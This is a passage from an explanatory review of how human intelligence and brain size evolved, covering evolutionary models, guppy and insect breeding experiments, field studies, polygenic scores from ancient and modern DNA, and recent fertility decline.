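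This calculation assumes that the covariances in living people or chimpanzees held throughout the period, and that the chosen species resembled the true ancestors. When Grabowski started from *Australopithecus africanus*, which was about 9 kilograms lighter than *afarensis*, selection on brain size alone could no longer explain the increase in body size under one set of covariances. His conclusion about body size also depends on heavier individuals having larger brains. Püschel and colleagues found no such link within hominin species, though missing body weights could have hidden it.

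The calculation also includes only two traits, so selection on an omitted trait could distort the results. In a comment published with the article, Bárbara Costa, Daniela Rossoni and Gabriel Marroig gave the limb bones and the pelvis as examples, but the follicles in González-Forero's model would have the same effect. Applying the simple table to the growth in his simulation gives selection of about 0.69 on the brain and 0.17 on the body, although the model has no direct selection on either.

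So the two results are compatible, because Grabowski's figure for the brain includes any effect larger brains had on fertility by bringing in food, which González-Forero counts as selection on follicles. If the covariances are roughly right, the figure is good evidence that larger brains were associated with higher fitness, but it does not show why.

### A model with culture in it

Muthukrishna, Doebeli and colleagues (2018), in *The Cultural Brain Hypothesis*, simulate culture explicitly. They start with 50 groups of ten individuals. Each inherits a brain size and a tendency to learn from others, and it can hold only as much knowledge as its brain has room for. It learns either alone or from its parent. In a second round, it can learn alone again or copy other members of the previous generation. Some individuals then move to another group, and some die before breeding. The chance of dying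 is:

death rate = (b² / 10,000) × e^(−λa/b)

Here b is brain size, a is knowledge, and λ measures how much knowledge helps survival. An individual with an empty brain of size 50 has a 25 per cent chance of dying. When λ is 1, filling that brain with knowledge lowers the chance to about 9 per cent. In most versions of the model, knowledge also improves an individual's chance of becoming a parent, and in every version, groups with more knowledge can grow larger.

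Muthukrishna and colleagues ran the simulation for 200,000 generations under many combinations of conditions and treated each outcome as a species. They then compared correlations across these simulated species with published ones for real primates.

| Correlation of brain size with | Simulated lone learners | Simulated social learners | Real primates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group size | 0.42 | 0.72 | 0.48 to 0.61 |
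| Amount of social learning | −0.23 | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Length of youth | −0.53 | 0.17 | 0.61 |

The correlation between brain size and group size is interesting because no rule in the model links them directly. Large brains hold more knowledge, knowledge supports larger groups, and larger groups give social learners more to copy. But the primate correlation for social learning drops to 0.36 after correction for shared ancestry, and the simulated correlation with length of youth is much too weak. The model represents a long youth only as the chance of a second round of learning from others. Its brain sizes are also in arbitrary units, so it cannot show why human brains stopped at about 1.3 kilograms.

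Direct selection on brain size is negative in this model. Of two individuals with the same knowledge, the one with the larger brain is more likely to die. Yet Muthukrishna and colleagues describe brains as selected for their ability to store and manage information. This description is reasonable because a large brain is worth having for the knowledge it can hold. González-Forero's model has a very similar sequence of causes, from brain to skill to offspring, but he and Gómez-Robles call the result a spandrel. Much of the disagreement is therefore about terminology.

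The models differ in how other people affect brain size. In González-Forero's model, foragers benefit from a partner's skill without learning it, so cooperation reduces the need for a large brain. In Muthukrishna's model, social learners have to store what they copy, so having more to copy can favour a larger brain. But the runaway increase in knowledge and brain size that Muthukrishna and colleagues propose for humans happens in their model only under narrow conditions. Copying has to be accurate, and breeding must not be confined to the few most knowledgeable individuals. When only those few breed, brains grow at first, but populations often get stuck relying on individual learning and are more likely to die out.

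### What data could decide between the models

González-Forero and Gómez-Robles recommend comparing growth as well as adult size, because two models can produce the same adult brain through different patterns of growth. The skulls of young hominins could show whether *Homo habilis* really finished growing its brain by the age of three. The model gives every species the brain and body size of a modern human newborn, which is another reason not to trust its early growth curves. It also predicts that human brains grow in spurts. Averages across many children could hide these spurts, but scans of the same children over several years would reveal them.

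Archaeology could test the other main factors, cooperation and culture. In the fitted mixes, *Homo sapiens* worked with partners for 40 per cent of the time they spent getting food and Neanderthals for 20 per cent, but González-Forero and Gómez-Robles know of no data to compare with these figures. Better dates for the start of cumulative culture would help test both models. If brains had grown to the size of *Homo heidelbergensis* brains long before tools became more complex, culture could not have caused this growth.

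The model assumes constant survival and should be compared with one in which skill also prevents deaths. Researchers could fit both versions to the same fossils and growth curves and see which does better. This has only recently become practical, because a single run now takes about four minutes instead of about three days. González-Forero estimates that a comparison involving hundreds of thousands of runs would now take months instead of about 800 years. So far, he and Gómez-Robles have compared one version with the evidence, without a statistical test. He says that his model illustrates why human brain size could have evolved but has not established why it did.

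None of these comparisons would show whether brains and fertility are linked through food or through shared genes. A link that depends on food should weaken when everyone has plenty to eat, because skill then brings little advantage, but it should remain if the same genes affect both traits separately. Researchers cannot test this by experiment on people, but they can breed animals for larger brains or faster learning, feed them all equally and count their young.

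## Breeding experiments and field studies on animals

Alexander Kotrschal, Niclas Kolm and their colleagues in Sweden have bred guppies, which are small tropical fish, for brain size. The large-brained fish had fewer young than the small-brained ones, the opposite of what would happen if the same genes increased both brain size and fertility. The experiment also shows the benefits and drawbacks of a larger brain for a fish, though a result from guppies can't establish what happened in human ancestors.

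### Guppies bred for large and small brains

Kotrschal, Rogell and colleagues (2013), in *Artificial Selection on Relative Brain Size in the Guppy Reveals Costs*, started with descendants of wild guppies from Trinidad. They set up three separate populations of 75 breeding pairs and bred two lines from each, one for large brains and one for small. Weighing a brain meant killing the fish, so they let each pair produce at least two broods first. They scored each parent by how far its brain weight was above or below that expected for its body length, and added each pair's two scores. The offspring of the highest-scoring fifth or quarter of pairs (the group's papers differ) continued the large-brained lines, and the offspring of the lowest-scoring pairs continued the small-brained lines.

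Three lines of each kind help rule out drift, because the same chance change in how well fish learn is unlikely to appear in all three large-brained lines and in none of the small-brained ones.

After two generations, the large-brained lines had brains 9 per cent larger for their body size than the small-brained lines. Marhounová, Kotrschal and colleagues (2019), in *Artificial selection on brain size leads to matching changes in overall number*, examined 53 females from the fifth generation, when the gap had reached 15.4 per cent. They broke each brain down into an even suspension of cell nuclei, stained the nuclei of neurons and counted them in samples. The large-brained females had 11.9 per cent more neurons than the small-brained females, at about the same density. These figures compare the two sets of lines, not selected with unselected fish, so part of each gap may come from brains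 shrinking in the small-brained lines.

*Expression change in Angiopoietin-1 underlies change in relative brain size in fish* attributes the fast response, which was similar in all three populations, to genetic variation the fish already carried. Selection in the wild had therefore not eliminated the variants that make guppy brains larger or smaller.

### Did larger brains make the fish better learners?

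In an early test, the researchers put cards with two and four symbols on opposite sides of a tank and gave food only beside one of the numbers. They later showed the cards without food and recorded which way each fish swam first. Large-brained females chose the rewarded number more often than small-brained females, but brain size made no clear difference among males.

The biologists Healy and Rowe questioned whether the large-brained fish were better at learning. Small-brained fish might have eaten less during training and so had less chance to connect the symbols with food. Large-brained fish might have been hungrier, since brains use a lot of energy, preferred four symbols from the start, or paid more attention to what they saw.

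Kotrschal, Rogell and colleagues (2013), in *The benefit of evolving a larger brain*, replied that the fish had no other food and that all of them ate every day. They had also tested untrained fish, which showed no significant preference for either number. This answers the objection about preferences well, because they drew the trained and untrained fish at random from the same lines. Their answer about hunger is weaker. In a separate test they offered 24 females an unfamiliar food and found no significant difference in how often the two kinds of fish ate it, but a sample that small could easily miss a moderate difference.

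*A larger brain confers a benefit in a spatial mate search learning* (Kotrschal, Corral-Lopez and colleagues, 2014) avoids the problem of food by using access to a female as the reward. The researchers sent 36 males through a maze with two dead ends and a female at the far end, once a day for two weeks. Search times did not differ significantly on the first day, but over the last three days large-brained males took 47 seconds on average and small-brained males took 86. The two groups left the starting area about equally quickly, so the large-brained males were probably not just more motivated. The evidence that they learned faster is weaker than those averages suggest, because the difference between the learning curves narrowly missed statistical significance when the researchers left out the first day.

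Temperament could still account for some of the results. In *ARTIFICIAL SELECTION ON RELATIVE BRAIN SIZE REVEALS A POSITIVE GENETIC CORRELATION*, Kotrschal, Lievens and colleagues (2014) linked larger brains to a more "proactive" personality. Large-brained guppies explore more and have a weaker hormonal response to stress, so they may do well in an unfamiliar tank without being better learners.

In *Brain size does not predict learning strategies in a serial reversal learning*, Boussard, Buechel and colleagues (2020) gave 96 female guppies a harder test, with mixed results. They trained the fish to find food under either a red disc or a yellow one, switched the rewarded colour after 30 trials, and went on to switch it ten times in all. An animal that grasps the rule "if the colour stops working, try the other" should adapt faster with each switch, but both the large-brained and the small-brained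 guppies got worse. By the end of the first task, the small-brained fish had been right 93 per cent of the time and the large-brained fish 98 per cent. On the last day of the final reversal, the figures were 63 and 68 per cent, not far above chance. Because neither group mastered the task, the results are weak evidence about which group was better at it.

Within each reversal, large-brained fish had a steeper learning curve. They also made more mistakes on the first trial after most switches, which Boussard and colleagues took as a sign that they remembered the old colour better. That is plausible, since the two groups had finished the previous reversal at about the same level. But a fish that starts lower and ends at the same level will have a steeper curve, so the faster learning and the better memory may be partly the same finding. Unless some guppies can grasp the rule, the result isn't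 good evidence that the two groups grasp it equally well.

### Fewer young, but longer lives for females

The large-brained lines had smaller guts as well as fewer offspring. This fits the expensive-tissue hypothesis, which Leslie Aiello and Peter Wheeler proposed in 1995. Under this hypothesis, an animal can grow a larger brain by growing less of another organ that uses a lot of energy. *The effect of brain size evolution on feeding propensity, digestive efficiency* adds that large-brained females grew more slowly in their first ten weeks and neither ate more nor digested their food better to make up for it.

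Large brains could spread despite these costs only if they improved survival or mating. Kotrschal, Buechel and colleagues (2015), in *Brain size affects female but not male survival under predation threat*, tested survival in six artificial streams. Each held 800 tagged guppies, split evenly by sex and brain size, with gravel shallows where they could hide. After several weeks the researchers added a pike cichlid, a fish that hunts guppies in the wild, and counted the survivors weekly for about three months.

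| Guppies | Estimated survival at the end |
|---|---|
| Large-brained females | 50.2% |
| Small-brained females | 43.6% |
| Large-brained males | 38.3% |
| Small-brained males | 40.0% |

Large-brained females survived 13.5 per cent longer on average than small-brained females, while brain size made no detectable difference to males' survival. Few fish had died before the predators arrived, and those deaths were unrelated to brain size, so the females' advantage was probably related to the predators. It is a little less certain that the effect of brain size differed between the sexes, because a direct comparison was statistically significant for the numbers alive at the end but not for survival time.

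The researchers suggest that colour cancelled any benefit males gained from larger brains. *Positive genetic correlation between brain size and sexual traits in male guppies* reports that breeding for larger brains also changed the males' sexual traits and made them more colourful. Bright males attract both females and predators, so the researchers had said beforehand that they could not predict the result for males. This makes their explanation more credible than one devised afterwards, but they did not test it by comparing males of equal brightness.

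Colour, temperament, gut size and fertility all changed in lines selected only for brain size. In Lande's equation, these are correlated responses. The difference in survival is therefore the combined effect of brain size and these other traits, and the experiment cannot isolate the direct effect of brain size.

The experiment also does not show whether a large brain raised fitness overall, because the weekly counts covered the tagged adults and not their young. Roughly, a female that lives 13.5 per cent longer and breeds at a steady rate has more offspring only if her broods are less than about 12 per cent smaller. The balance would change with the number of predators and the amount of food. The fish in the streams ate nearly as much as they wanted every day, so the experiment would have understated any disadvantage of a large brain that appears only in hungry animals.

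### Breeding flies and wasps to learn

Other researchers have bred animals for learning ability itself. Liefting, Rohmann and colleagues (2019), in *What are the costs of learning?*, distinguish two kinds of cost. Induced costs arise when an animal forms or recalls a memory, while constitutive costs come from having the neural machinery for learning, whether or not the animal learns anything.

In fruit flies, both the ability to learn and its use seem to have drawbacks. The biologists Mery and Kawecki found that selection for better learning produced larvae that competed less well for scarce food. In other work, they found that forming long-term memories made flies less able to withstand starvation. Burger and colleagues found a trade-off in which better learners lived shorter lives.

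Nepoux, Babin and colleagues (2015), in *Quantitative genetics of learning ability and resistance to stress in Drosophila melanogaster*, looked for similar links in flies that had not been selected for learning. They inbred 12 lines from a Swiss population and crossed them in all 144 combinations to separate each line's genetic contribution from other parental influences. They taught the flies to avoid a smell by shaking them whenever it was present. Depending on the line, between 73 and 83 per cent of flies then chose the safe smell, and much of this variation was genetic. Learning in this population could therefore still improve if selection favoured it.

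The researchers found no genetic correlation between learning and survival on poor food, growth rate or resistance to a bacterial infection. But with only 12 lines, a correlation has to reach about 0.58 to be statistically significant, so they could have missed a moderate trade-off. They started with 50 lines, but most died out, and the survivors may have carried fewer harmful genes than the population they came from. They also did not measure lifespan or competition between larvae, so their results do not contradict the earlier experiments.

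Liefting and colleagues worked with *Nasonia vitripennis*, a tiny wasp that lays its eggs in fly pupae. They let females find pupae on blue or yellow paper for an hour and tested a day later which colour the wasps preferred. They bred four lines from the quickest learners and four control lines from mothers chosen at random. After ten generations, the learning score in the selected lines had risen from 23 to 34, on a scale where 0 is chance and 100 is perfect. This means the wasps' correct choices rose from about 61 or 62 per cent to about 67 per cent.

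The selected wasps' brains were no larger than those of the controls. Their estimated death rate was 22 per cent higher, but the 95 per cent confidence interval ran from 12 per cent lower to 69 per cent higher, so the data are compatible with a substantially shorter lifespan or with no reduction at all. Liefting and colleagues also relaxed the selection, reasoning that an ability with drawbacks should fade once selection no longer favours it. Lines that they selected only once every six or seven generations still learned better than the controls at generation 36. The researchers concluded that the disadvantages of fast learning were modest.

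The trade-offs may differ between the guppies and the wasps because the researchers selected for different traits. Breeding for brain size enlarges the whole organ, all of which needs energy, whereas breeding for a particular kind of learning can favour changes in how existing neurons work, which need much less. The trade-offs of a large brain are therefore an unreliable guide to those of intelligence.

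### Do clever animals do better in the wild?

Breeding experiments show what happens when people select for learning or brain size. To find out whether natural selection also favours these traits, researchers test animals individually and then record how long they live or how many young they raise. Madden, Ellis and colleagues (2025), in *How does cognition determine an individual’s fitness?*, reviewed 45 such studies of 26 species. Of 211 relationships between performance on a test and a measure of fitness, 149 were not statistically significant, 48 favoured better performers and 14 favoured worse ones. The 70 per cent figure that Leadbeater and Thornton cite comes from this review and refers to these relationships, not to whole studies.

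Madden and colleagues had planned to combine the effect sizes but decided that the data were not good enough. Instead, they counted how many results were significantly positive, significantly negative or neither, a method called vote counting. This method ignores how large an effect is and treats a failure to detect one as a vote for no effect. If quick learners survived better in every species, but each study was so small that it had only a 30 per cent chance of detecting this, about 70 per cent of the results would still be non-significant.

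Chance alone does not easily explain the significant results. If cognition never affected fitness, about 5 per cent of the 211 tests, or 10 or 11, should be significant by chance, split evenly between positive and negative. There were 62 in the review, more than three quarters of them positive. But this comparison assumes that researchers published all their results, and there are signs that they did not. Larger studies should detect real effects more often, yet those in the review reported significant results less often. None of the researchers had registered their analyses in advance, and 43 of the 62 significant relationships were restricted in some way, such as applying to only one sex. Such restrictions might reflect the limits of a true effect, or they might be chance patterns that someone found by searching through the data.

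Birds account for 28 of the 45 studies and 153 of the 211 relationships. They were also more likely to show positive effects than negative ones, and the evidence that positive effects are more common overall weakened when Madden and colleagues allowed for the type of animal. Their conclusion is therefore largely about birds, many of them songbirds that visit feeders and nest where researchers can watch them.

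Survival was more likely than reproduction to be linked with cognition. This is surprising, since producing offspring is a more direct measure of fitness, but reproduction was poorly measured. At best, studies counted the young that reached independence in a single year, although many of the species breed for several years. Sol, Bateman-Neubert and colleagues (2025), in *The evolutionary puzzle of cognition*, note that most studies last only two or three years, which is too short to include a rare drought or hard winter, when cleverness might matter most. In social species, a few skilled animals may also help the rest of the group, which reduces the differences in survival and reproduction between them.

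### When selection has already done its work

Even a perfect study might find no link between a useful ability and fitness. If an ability helps so much that every animal without it has died out, the ability has reached fixation, and researchers cannot compare animals that have it with animals that lack it. Almost all wolves can see, for example, so counting their cubs would not reveal the benefit of sight.

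A trait can also vary around the best value. In the earlier invented example of total selection, animals with brains of size 3 had the most offspring. If selection has brought the population close to that size, smaller-brained and larger-brained animals do equally well. A straight line fitted to brain size and number of offspring will then be flat, even though having a brain accounts for nearly half of the animals' offspring.

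Selection also tends to use up the heritable variation in a trait. According to Sol and colleagues, researchers found no significant heritable variation in learning among wild Australian magpies or toutouwai, small New Zealand birds. This might mean that selection has no variation to act on, or that it has already removed the variation. Noisy tests might also have hidden a genetic difference.

The mountain chickadee is the best example of ongoing selection on a cognitive ability. These small North American birds hide food in autumn and depend on finding it in winter. Juveniles that do better on spatial memory tests are more likely to survive to their second year, and spatial memory in this species is highly heritable. The tests also resemble what the birds do every day, which makes it easier to see why doing well on them should help a bird survive.

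Healy, who had doubted the first guppy test, reviewed the field evidence in *Demonstrating the reproductive consequences of cognition* (2025). She reports similar survival benefits for grey mouse lemurs and striped mice, but pheasants that did worse on cognitive tasks survived better. She finds no clear evidence yet that better cognition leads to more young, partly because body size and condition have such large effects on breeding.

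Healy suggests studying what animals learn from their own breeding attempts. In one experiment, zebra finches built nests from material of a colour they had not wanted. Those that then raised young preferred that colour for their next nest. The birds evidently connect the material with the outcome, but it is not yet known whether those that learn this best raise more young over their lives.

### From fish and birds to people

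The guppy experiments bear directly on the by-product explanation of intelligence because the researchers selected only for brain size, so any improvement in learning was a correlated response. If the large-brained fish really are better learners, their greater intelligence arose as a by-product, even though it may now help females escape predators. The experiments do not show that human intelligence arose in the same way, because people chose which fish would breed, and the dispute about human ancestors is over what determined which of them reproduced.

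The experiments also give an idea of how fast brain size can evolve. If half the 15.4 per cent gap came from brains getting larger, they grew by about 1.4 per cent a generation. At that rate a brain would triple in size in fewer than 80 generations, while the hominin brain took about 100,000. No population could keep up the guppies' pace for long, because useful variants would run out and the drawbacks of larger brains would mount. Even so, the comparison suggests that our ancestors' brains grew slowly because selection for larger brains was weak, intermittent or opposed by those drawbacks, rather than because brains are hard to enlarge.

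Those drawbacks may have been different in humans. In National Geographic's *scientists breed smarter fish but reveal the costs of big brains*, Aiello was wary of extending the result beyond guppies, since a large brain can involve different trade-offs in different species. She wanted to see the experiment repeated in mammals such as mice. But mice lack language, accumulated culture and a childhood of a dozen years or more, any of which could change the net benefit of a larger brain. Evidence of selection in our own lineage therefore has to come from human genes and family records.

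## Genetic records of selection on human cognition

DNA from old skeletons can show whether the gene variants associated with quick learning became more common over time. Family records can show whether people who carry those variants now have more or fewer children. Geneticists add up the effects of thousands of these variants because each effect is tiny.

### How a polygenic score works

A polygenic score is a sum of many small genetic effects used to predict a trait. To build one, geneticists take hundreds of thousands of people and measure, at millions of places in the genome, how the trait changes with each extra copy of an allele. A person's score is then:

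score = w₁G₁ + w₂G₂ + w₃G₃ + …

Here G is the number of copies the person carries (0, 1 or 2) and w is the estimated effect of each copy. If three alleles change expected schooling by 0.03, 0.02 and −0.01 years per copy, someone with two copies of the first, none of the second and one of the third scores 0.05 years.

Geneticists often study schooling instead of intelligence because far more people have reported how long they studied than have taken an intelligence test. Kong, Frigge and colleagues (2017), in *Selection against variants in the genome associated with educational attainment*, used 620,000 variants to build a score that explained 3.74 per cent of the variance in Icelanders' schooling. The strongest single variant explained 0.1 per cent. The score's correlation with schooling was only about 0.19, so it predicts one person's schooling poorly, but it is useful for studying the average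 of a large group. Among 1,577 Icelanders who took an IQ test, each additional standard deviation of the score was associated with 3.8 more IQ points.

The weights in a polygenic score are correlations, and they can arise in several ways. An allele might affect how a brain learns, or how persistent or healthy a person is. Parents who carry it might raise their children differently. It might also be more common in a region with good schools. Comparisons within families remove most of the last two effects, because each child inherits a parent's alleles at random, but few family studies are large enough to give precise weights.

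### Separating selection from migration and drift

A population's average score can change without selection. Farmers from the Near East moved into Europe and mixed with the hunter-gatherers there, and herders from the steppe arrived later. If an allele was more common among the farmers than among the hunter-gatherers, it became more common in Europe when the farmers arrived, whatever its effect on fitness. Drift also changes allele frequencies.

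Akbari, Perry and colleagues (2026), in *Ancient DNA reveals pervasive directional selection across West Eurasia*, tried to remove both influences. They analysed DNA from 15,836 ancient people from Europe and the Near East, who lived over a span of 18,000 years, and from 6,438 modern people. For each of 9.7 million variants, they fitted an equation that can be written roughly as:

log-odds of the allele's frequency = constant + s × time + ancestry

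The log-odds of a frequency p is the logarithm of p / (1 − p), which changes at a constant rate under constant selection. The ancestry term uses the genetic similarity of every pair of people in the sample to predict how often each person's population should carry the allele. The selection coefficient, s, measures the trend over time that ancestry does not explain. Selection is the likely cause if an allele became more common over time among people with the same mixture of ancestors, and did so consistently across the region.

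The polygenic score for height had an extremely strong trend over time without the ancestry term, but the trend was no longer statistically significant when the term was included. Akbari and colleagues estimate that directional selection, which consistently favours or disfavours an allele, accounts for only about 2 per cent of the change in allele frequencies. Even so, they found 479 places in the genome where the probability of such selection was above 99 per cent.

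### The rise in scores over ten thousand years

After this correction, the score that predicts intelligence test results today rose by 0.74 standard deviations over 10,000 years, with a standard error of 0.12. The score for schooling rose by 0.63 and the score for household income by 1.12, with similar standard errors. Most of the rise happened more than 2,000 years ago.

If the genetic score had a correlation of 0.2 with test results, its rise of 0.74 standard deviations would predict a gain of only about 0.15 standard deviations in those results, or two IQ points, among people raised in modern conditions. The full genetic change could be larger, because alleles missing from the score may also have changed in frequency.

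Uncorrected differences in ancestry might still have produced the trend, so Akbari and colleagues repeated the test for schooling with weights from East Asian studies. Ancestry differences within East Asia are unrelated to those in ancient Europe, so they should not create the same false trend. The rise appeared again with these weights and with weights from family studies, though the family result was less convincing, since chance alone would produce one as strong 1.6 to 2.9 per cent of the time.

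The selection was spread thinly across the genome. The trends in intelligence, income and schooling disappeared only after the researchers dropped between 449 and 1,056 places in the genome. Variants linked to blood, immunity and inflammation were strongly overrepresented among the places with clear selection, while those linked to behaviour and mental illness were not clearly overrepresented. The score for brain volume showed no trend, even though alleles for larger brains tend to go with more schooling. This doesn't support the idea that the rise continued the earlier growth of the hominin brain.

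### Why the target of selection is unknown

For most of this period nobody in the region could read, and no one took intelligence tests. Akbari and colleagues warn that effects measured in industrial societies may not describe the traits that helped people in the past. They found that the score for being a smoker fell by 0.68 standard deviations over the same 10,000 years. Tobacco reached Europe only about 500 years ago, so selection must have acted on another effect of those alleles.

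Pleiotropy, in which one gene affects several traits, makes it hard to tell which trait selection favoured. The alleles that raised the scores for intelligence, income and schooling overlap heavily with alleles that lower the risk of type 2 diabetes, and the score for body fat fell by more than one standard deviation. Farming life may have favoured a different metabolism and raised the intelligence score as a correlated response, or selection may have favoured some mental ability and changed the metabolic scores as a result. Akbari and colleagues also separated the cognitive part of the schooling score from the part that reflects other qualities, but both had risen by amounts that did not differ significantly.

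Kong and colleagues describe a stretch of chromosome 17 that is reversed in some people. One version is associated with less schooling, a smaller space inside the skull and more neuroticism. Its carriers nevertheless have more children and have them earlier, and previous research found signs that selection had favoured it. Its association with less schooling could not be inferred from its spread alone.

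### The opposite trend in recent generations

Selection has been lowering the average schooling score in modern Iceland. Kong and colleagues studied 109,120 people born between 1910 and 1975. For each extra standard deviation of the score, women had 0.084 fewer children and men 0.054 fewer. The women averaged 2.84 children and passed on half their genes, so selection among mothers lowered the next generation's average by (0.084 / 2) / 2.84, or about 0.015 standard deviations. The same calculation for fathers gives about 0.010. High scorers also have their children later, which slows the spread of their genes and brings the total decline to about 0.03 standard deviations per generation.

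The average scores of Icelanders born since 1940 fell at a rate consistent with this estimate. Data for earlier birth years are less reliable because people with high scores tend to live longer, so those who survived to give DNA were not typical of their generation.

Kong and colleagues note that a sample of about 20,000 Americans born between 1931 and 1953 had already shown the same trend. Selection in that generation was equivalent to about a month and a half less schooling. *Human Capital Mediates Natural Selection in Contemporary Humans* (Hugh-Jones and Abdellaoui, 2022) found the same trend in a database of British volunteers. Giving more weight to the kinds of people who seldom volunteer increased the estimates by 48 per cent on average.

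| Population | Score | Change per generation, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| West Eurasia, past 10,000 years | Intelligence tests | +0.002 |
| West Eurasia, past 10,000 years | Schooling | +0.002 |
| Iceland, parents born 1910–1975 | Schooling | −0.030 |
| Britain, parents born before 1970 | Schooling | −0.030 |
| Britain, parents born before 1970 | Cognitive ability | −0.014 |

The figures for West Eurasia average the total change over about 345 generations. At the modern rate, the whole ancient rise in the schooling score would disappear in about 21 generations, or 600 years. The comparison is rough because each study built its scores differently, and in some centuries the ancient scores may have risen or fallen much faster than the average.

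The modern trend's effect on intelligence itself is harder to estimate. In Iceland, the measured decline in the schooling score corresponds to 0.04 IQ points per decade. Kong and colleagues extrapolate this to 0.3 points per decade by assuming that the alleles their score misses affect births and IQ in the same way as those it captures. In *Natural Selection Across Three Generations of Americans*, Hugh-Jones and Edwards (2024) correct for the same omission and estimate about 0.6 points per generation, a figure they say "can only be considered a guess".

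IQ scores rose by about 3 points per decade between 1932 and 1978, ten times the larger Icelandic estimate and in the opposite direction. This rise, known as the Flynn effect, was far too fast to be genetic. *Natural selection on reproductive timing varies by education in twentieth-century Estonia* notes that women in Europe and the United States also began having children later, even though selection strongly favours early motherhood.

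### Schooling and age at first birth

Longer education explains only part of why people with high scores have fewer children. When Kong and colleagues compared Icelandic women with the same amount of schooling, the link between score and number of children shrank by about a quarter. In Britain, Hugh-Jones and Abdellaoui attribute 37 to 39 per cent of the effect on the schooling and cognitive scores to the age at which people left education. Icelandic men with higher scores had fewer children, even though men with more schooling had slightly more.

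The age at which people start a family seems to matter more. Excluding children born to Icelandic mothers aged 21 or younger, who were 18 per cent of all the children, removes the correlation between the schooling score and how many children a woman has. In Britain, the direction of selection reversed for 18 of the 33 scores studied when researchers compared women who had their first child at the same age. Kong and colleagues suggest that the schooling score partly reflects a tendency to plan ahead and delay gratification. Selection may now be acting against that tendency, or against anything else that postpones a first child, and may depend little on how well people reason.

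Hugh-Jones and Abdellaoui offer an economic explanation. People who can earn more can afford more children, but they also give up more pay for each hour of childcare. The second effect should be strongest among poorer people and single parents, and in Britain selection was concentrated in these groups. The American data fit this explanation less well. Hugh-Jones and Edwards found stronger selection among poorer and unmarried people, but no clear difference by education or by age at first birth.

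The balance between these effects can change with the economy. *Socio-economic status is a social construct with heritable components and genetic consequences* describes about 15,000 English wills from the sixteenth to the twentieth centuries, in which the richest men left nearly twice as many children as the poorest. Around the world, higher incomes generally became associated with fewer children after industrialisation. The same alleles could therefore have become more common in one century and less common in another. This does not explain why the ancient trend had levelled off by about 2,000 years ago, long before industrialisation.

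### Why scores cannot rank populations

Average polygenic scores cannot be used to rank populations by inborn intelligence. Many of the variants in a score have no effect themselves but are often inherited with nearby variants that do, and this association can weaken or disappear outside the population in which geneticists estimated the weights. An important allele may also be missing from the score because it was rare in the original sample. And if geneticists attributed even a little of the effect of good schools to alleles that were common where those schools were, thousands of small errors could add up to a large false difference between populations.

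Finding a trend is less demanding than comparing average levels. The East Asian weights were useful for checking the ancient rise because alleles tended to have effects in the same direction in both regions. Comparing average levels would also require accurate effect sizes and the inclusion of all important alleles.

Even a polygenic score with perfect weights would predict only how people differ when they grow up in similar conditions. In the late twentieth century, Americans' schooling and IQ scores rose while selection lowered the corresponding polygenic scores, so ranking generations by polygenic score would have put an earlier generation ahead of its better-educated successors. Because the measure can fail this way within one population, it is no basis for comparing populations that differ in ancestry, schools and nutrition.

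### Harmful mutations and the upkeep of the brain

Polygenic scores consist mostly of common variants and leave out the rare ones that do the most damage. Every child has dozens of mutations that neither parent inherited. Most make no difference, but a few disable a gene the brain needs. Selection removes these harmful alleles when their carriers have fewer children, while mutation keeps adding new harmful alleles. The two processes cancel out at a frequency called mutation-selection balance.

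Let q be the frequency of harmful copies of a gene, and let s be the proportion by which one such copy reduces a carrier's number of offspring. Selection removes about s × q in each generation. If new harmful copies arise at a rate u, the balance is at:

q = u / s

Suppose one copy of a gene in 100,000 mutates to a harmful version each generation. If carriers of the harmful version have 1 per cent fewer children than other people, one copy in 1,000 will be harmful. If carriers have half as many children, the figure falls to one in 50,000. If they have none, it is one in 100,000, and every case is a new mutation.

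Selection should keep the most harmful alleles the rarest, and geneticists broadly find this pattern. Mutations that disable one copy of certain genes cause severe intellectual disability. Many cases arise from new mutations, and the people affected seldom have children. Common variants have tiny effects. Akbari and colleagues note that brain traits depend on more places in the genome than blood and immune traits do, with a smaller average effect at each. This would be expected if selection had kept the more damaging alleles rare.

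Mutation also helps to explain why people still differ genetically in an ability that selection may have favoured for a long time. So many genes are active in the brain that new mutations constantly replace some of the variation that selection removes. The supply of new mutations is now enormous because the human population is so large. In Templeton's example, a specific change to one letter of DNA has a one in a billion chance of arising in each copy of a gene. A population of 500 has a one in a million chance of producing that change in any generation, whereas 6.8 billion people would produce it about 14 times.

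Selection has probably helped to keep human brains working, even in generations when alleles linked to schooling became less common. This is a much weaker claim than saying that selection favours high intelligence. Mutations that cause intellectual disability often also cause seizures or other illnesses, and any of these conditions could reduce the number of children a person has. Selection for a middle value could also explain why alleles with large effects are rare, because it works against alleles that move a trait far in either direction.

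### What recent DNA can say about origins

People already had language and modern-sized brains ten thousand years ago. The ancient trend covers less than 0.5% of the history of the genus *Homo*, in only one part of the world.

The recent record makes it risky to assume that selection pushed steadily in one direction before that. The schooling score rose, levelled off and then fell within 10,000 years, and many other alleles also changed direction. About a third of recently favoured alleles are roughly ten times older than they would be if selection had favoured them at the same rate from the start. Kong and colleagues think it reasonable to assume that selection favoured alleles linked to schooling at some time in our species' history. Ancient DNA supports this assumption for part of that history, although selection may have favoured those alleles for some other effect.

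A longer record of polygenic scores would still miss much of what matters for the origin of intelligence. These scores are based on comparisons between people with different alleles, so they leave out any allele that helped build the human brain and then reached fixation.

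## Whether human behaviour has departed from fitness

People are having fewer children in nearly every country. According to the United Nations' *World Population Prospects 2024* (2024), a woman worldwide could expect an average of 3.31 live births over her lifetime at 1990 rates, and 2.25 at 2024 rates. More than half of all countries and areas are now below 2.1, roughly the level at which a population stays the same size without migration, and nearly a fifth are below 1.4.

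South Korea has one of the lowest fertility rates. The Korea Times' *Korea's births rise 6.7% to 254,300 in 2025* (2026) reports that the rate rose by 0.05 in 2025 to 0.8 births per woman, and was 0.63 in Seoul. If a rate of 0.8 persisted, each generation would be about 38 per cent as large as the one before it (0.8 / 2.1). The true decline may be smaller, because the rate adds up births at every age in a single year and so falls while women are postponing births. The average age of Korean mothers rose by 0.2 years in 2025. At that pace, postponement removes roughly a fifth of births from each year's count. Lifetime births would then be nearer 1.0 per woman than 0.8, still less than half the 2.1 needed for a stable population.

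Very low fertility rates have also spread beyond the rich countries. Qazinform's *Global fertility may have fallen below replacement level for the first time* describes work by the economists Jesús Fernández-Villaverde and Patrick Norrick, who list 2025 rates of 0.87 children per woman in Thailand, 1.01 in Colombia and 1.51 in Mexico. They calculate that the world's rate in 2026 could be no higher than 2.19. They put replacement at 2.20, a little above the usual 2.1, because death rates and sex ratios vary between countries. The United Nations projected 2.23 for that year, and the economists accept that a gap this small is within measurement error.

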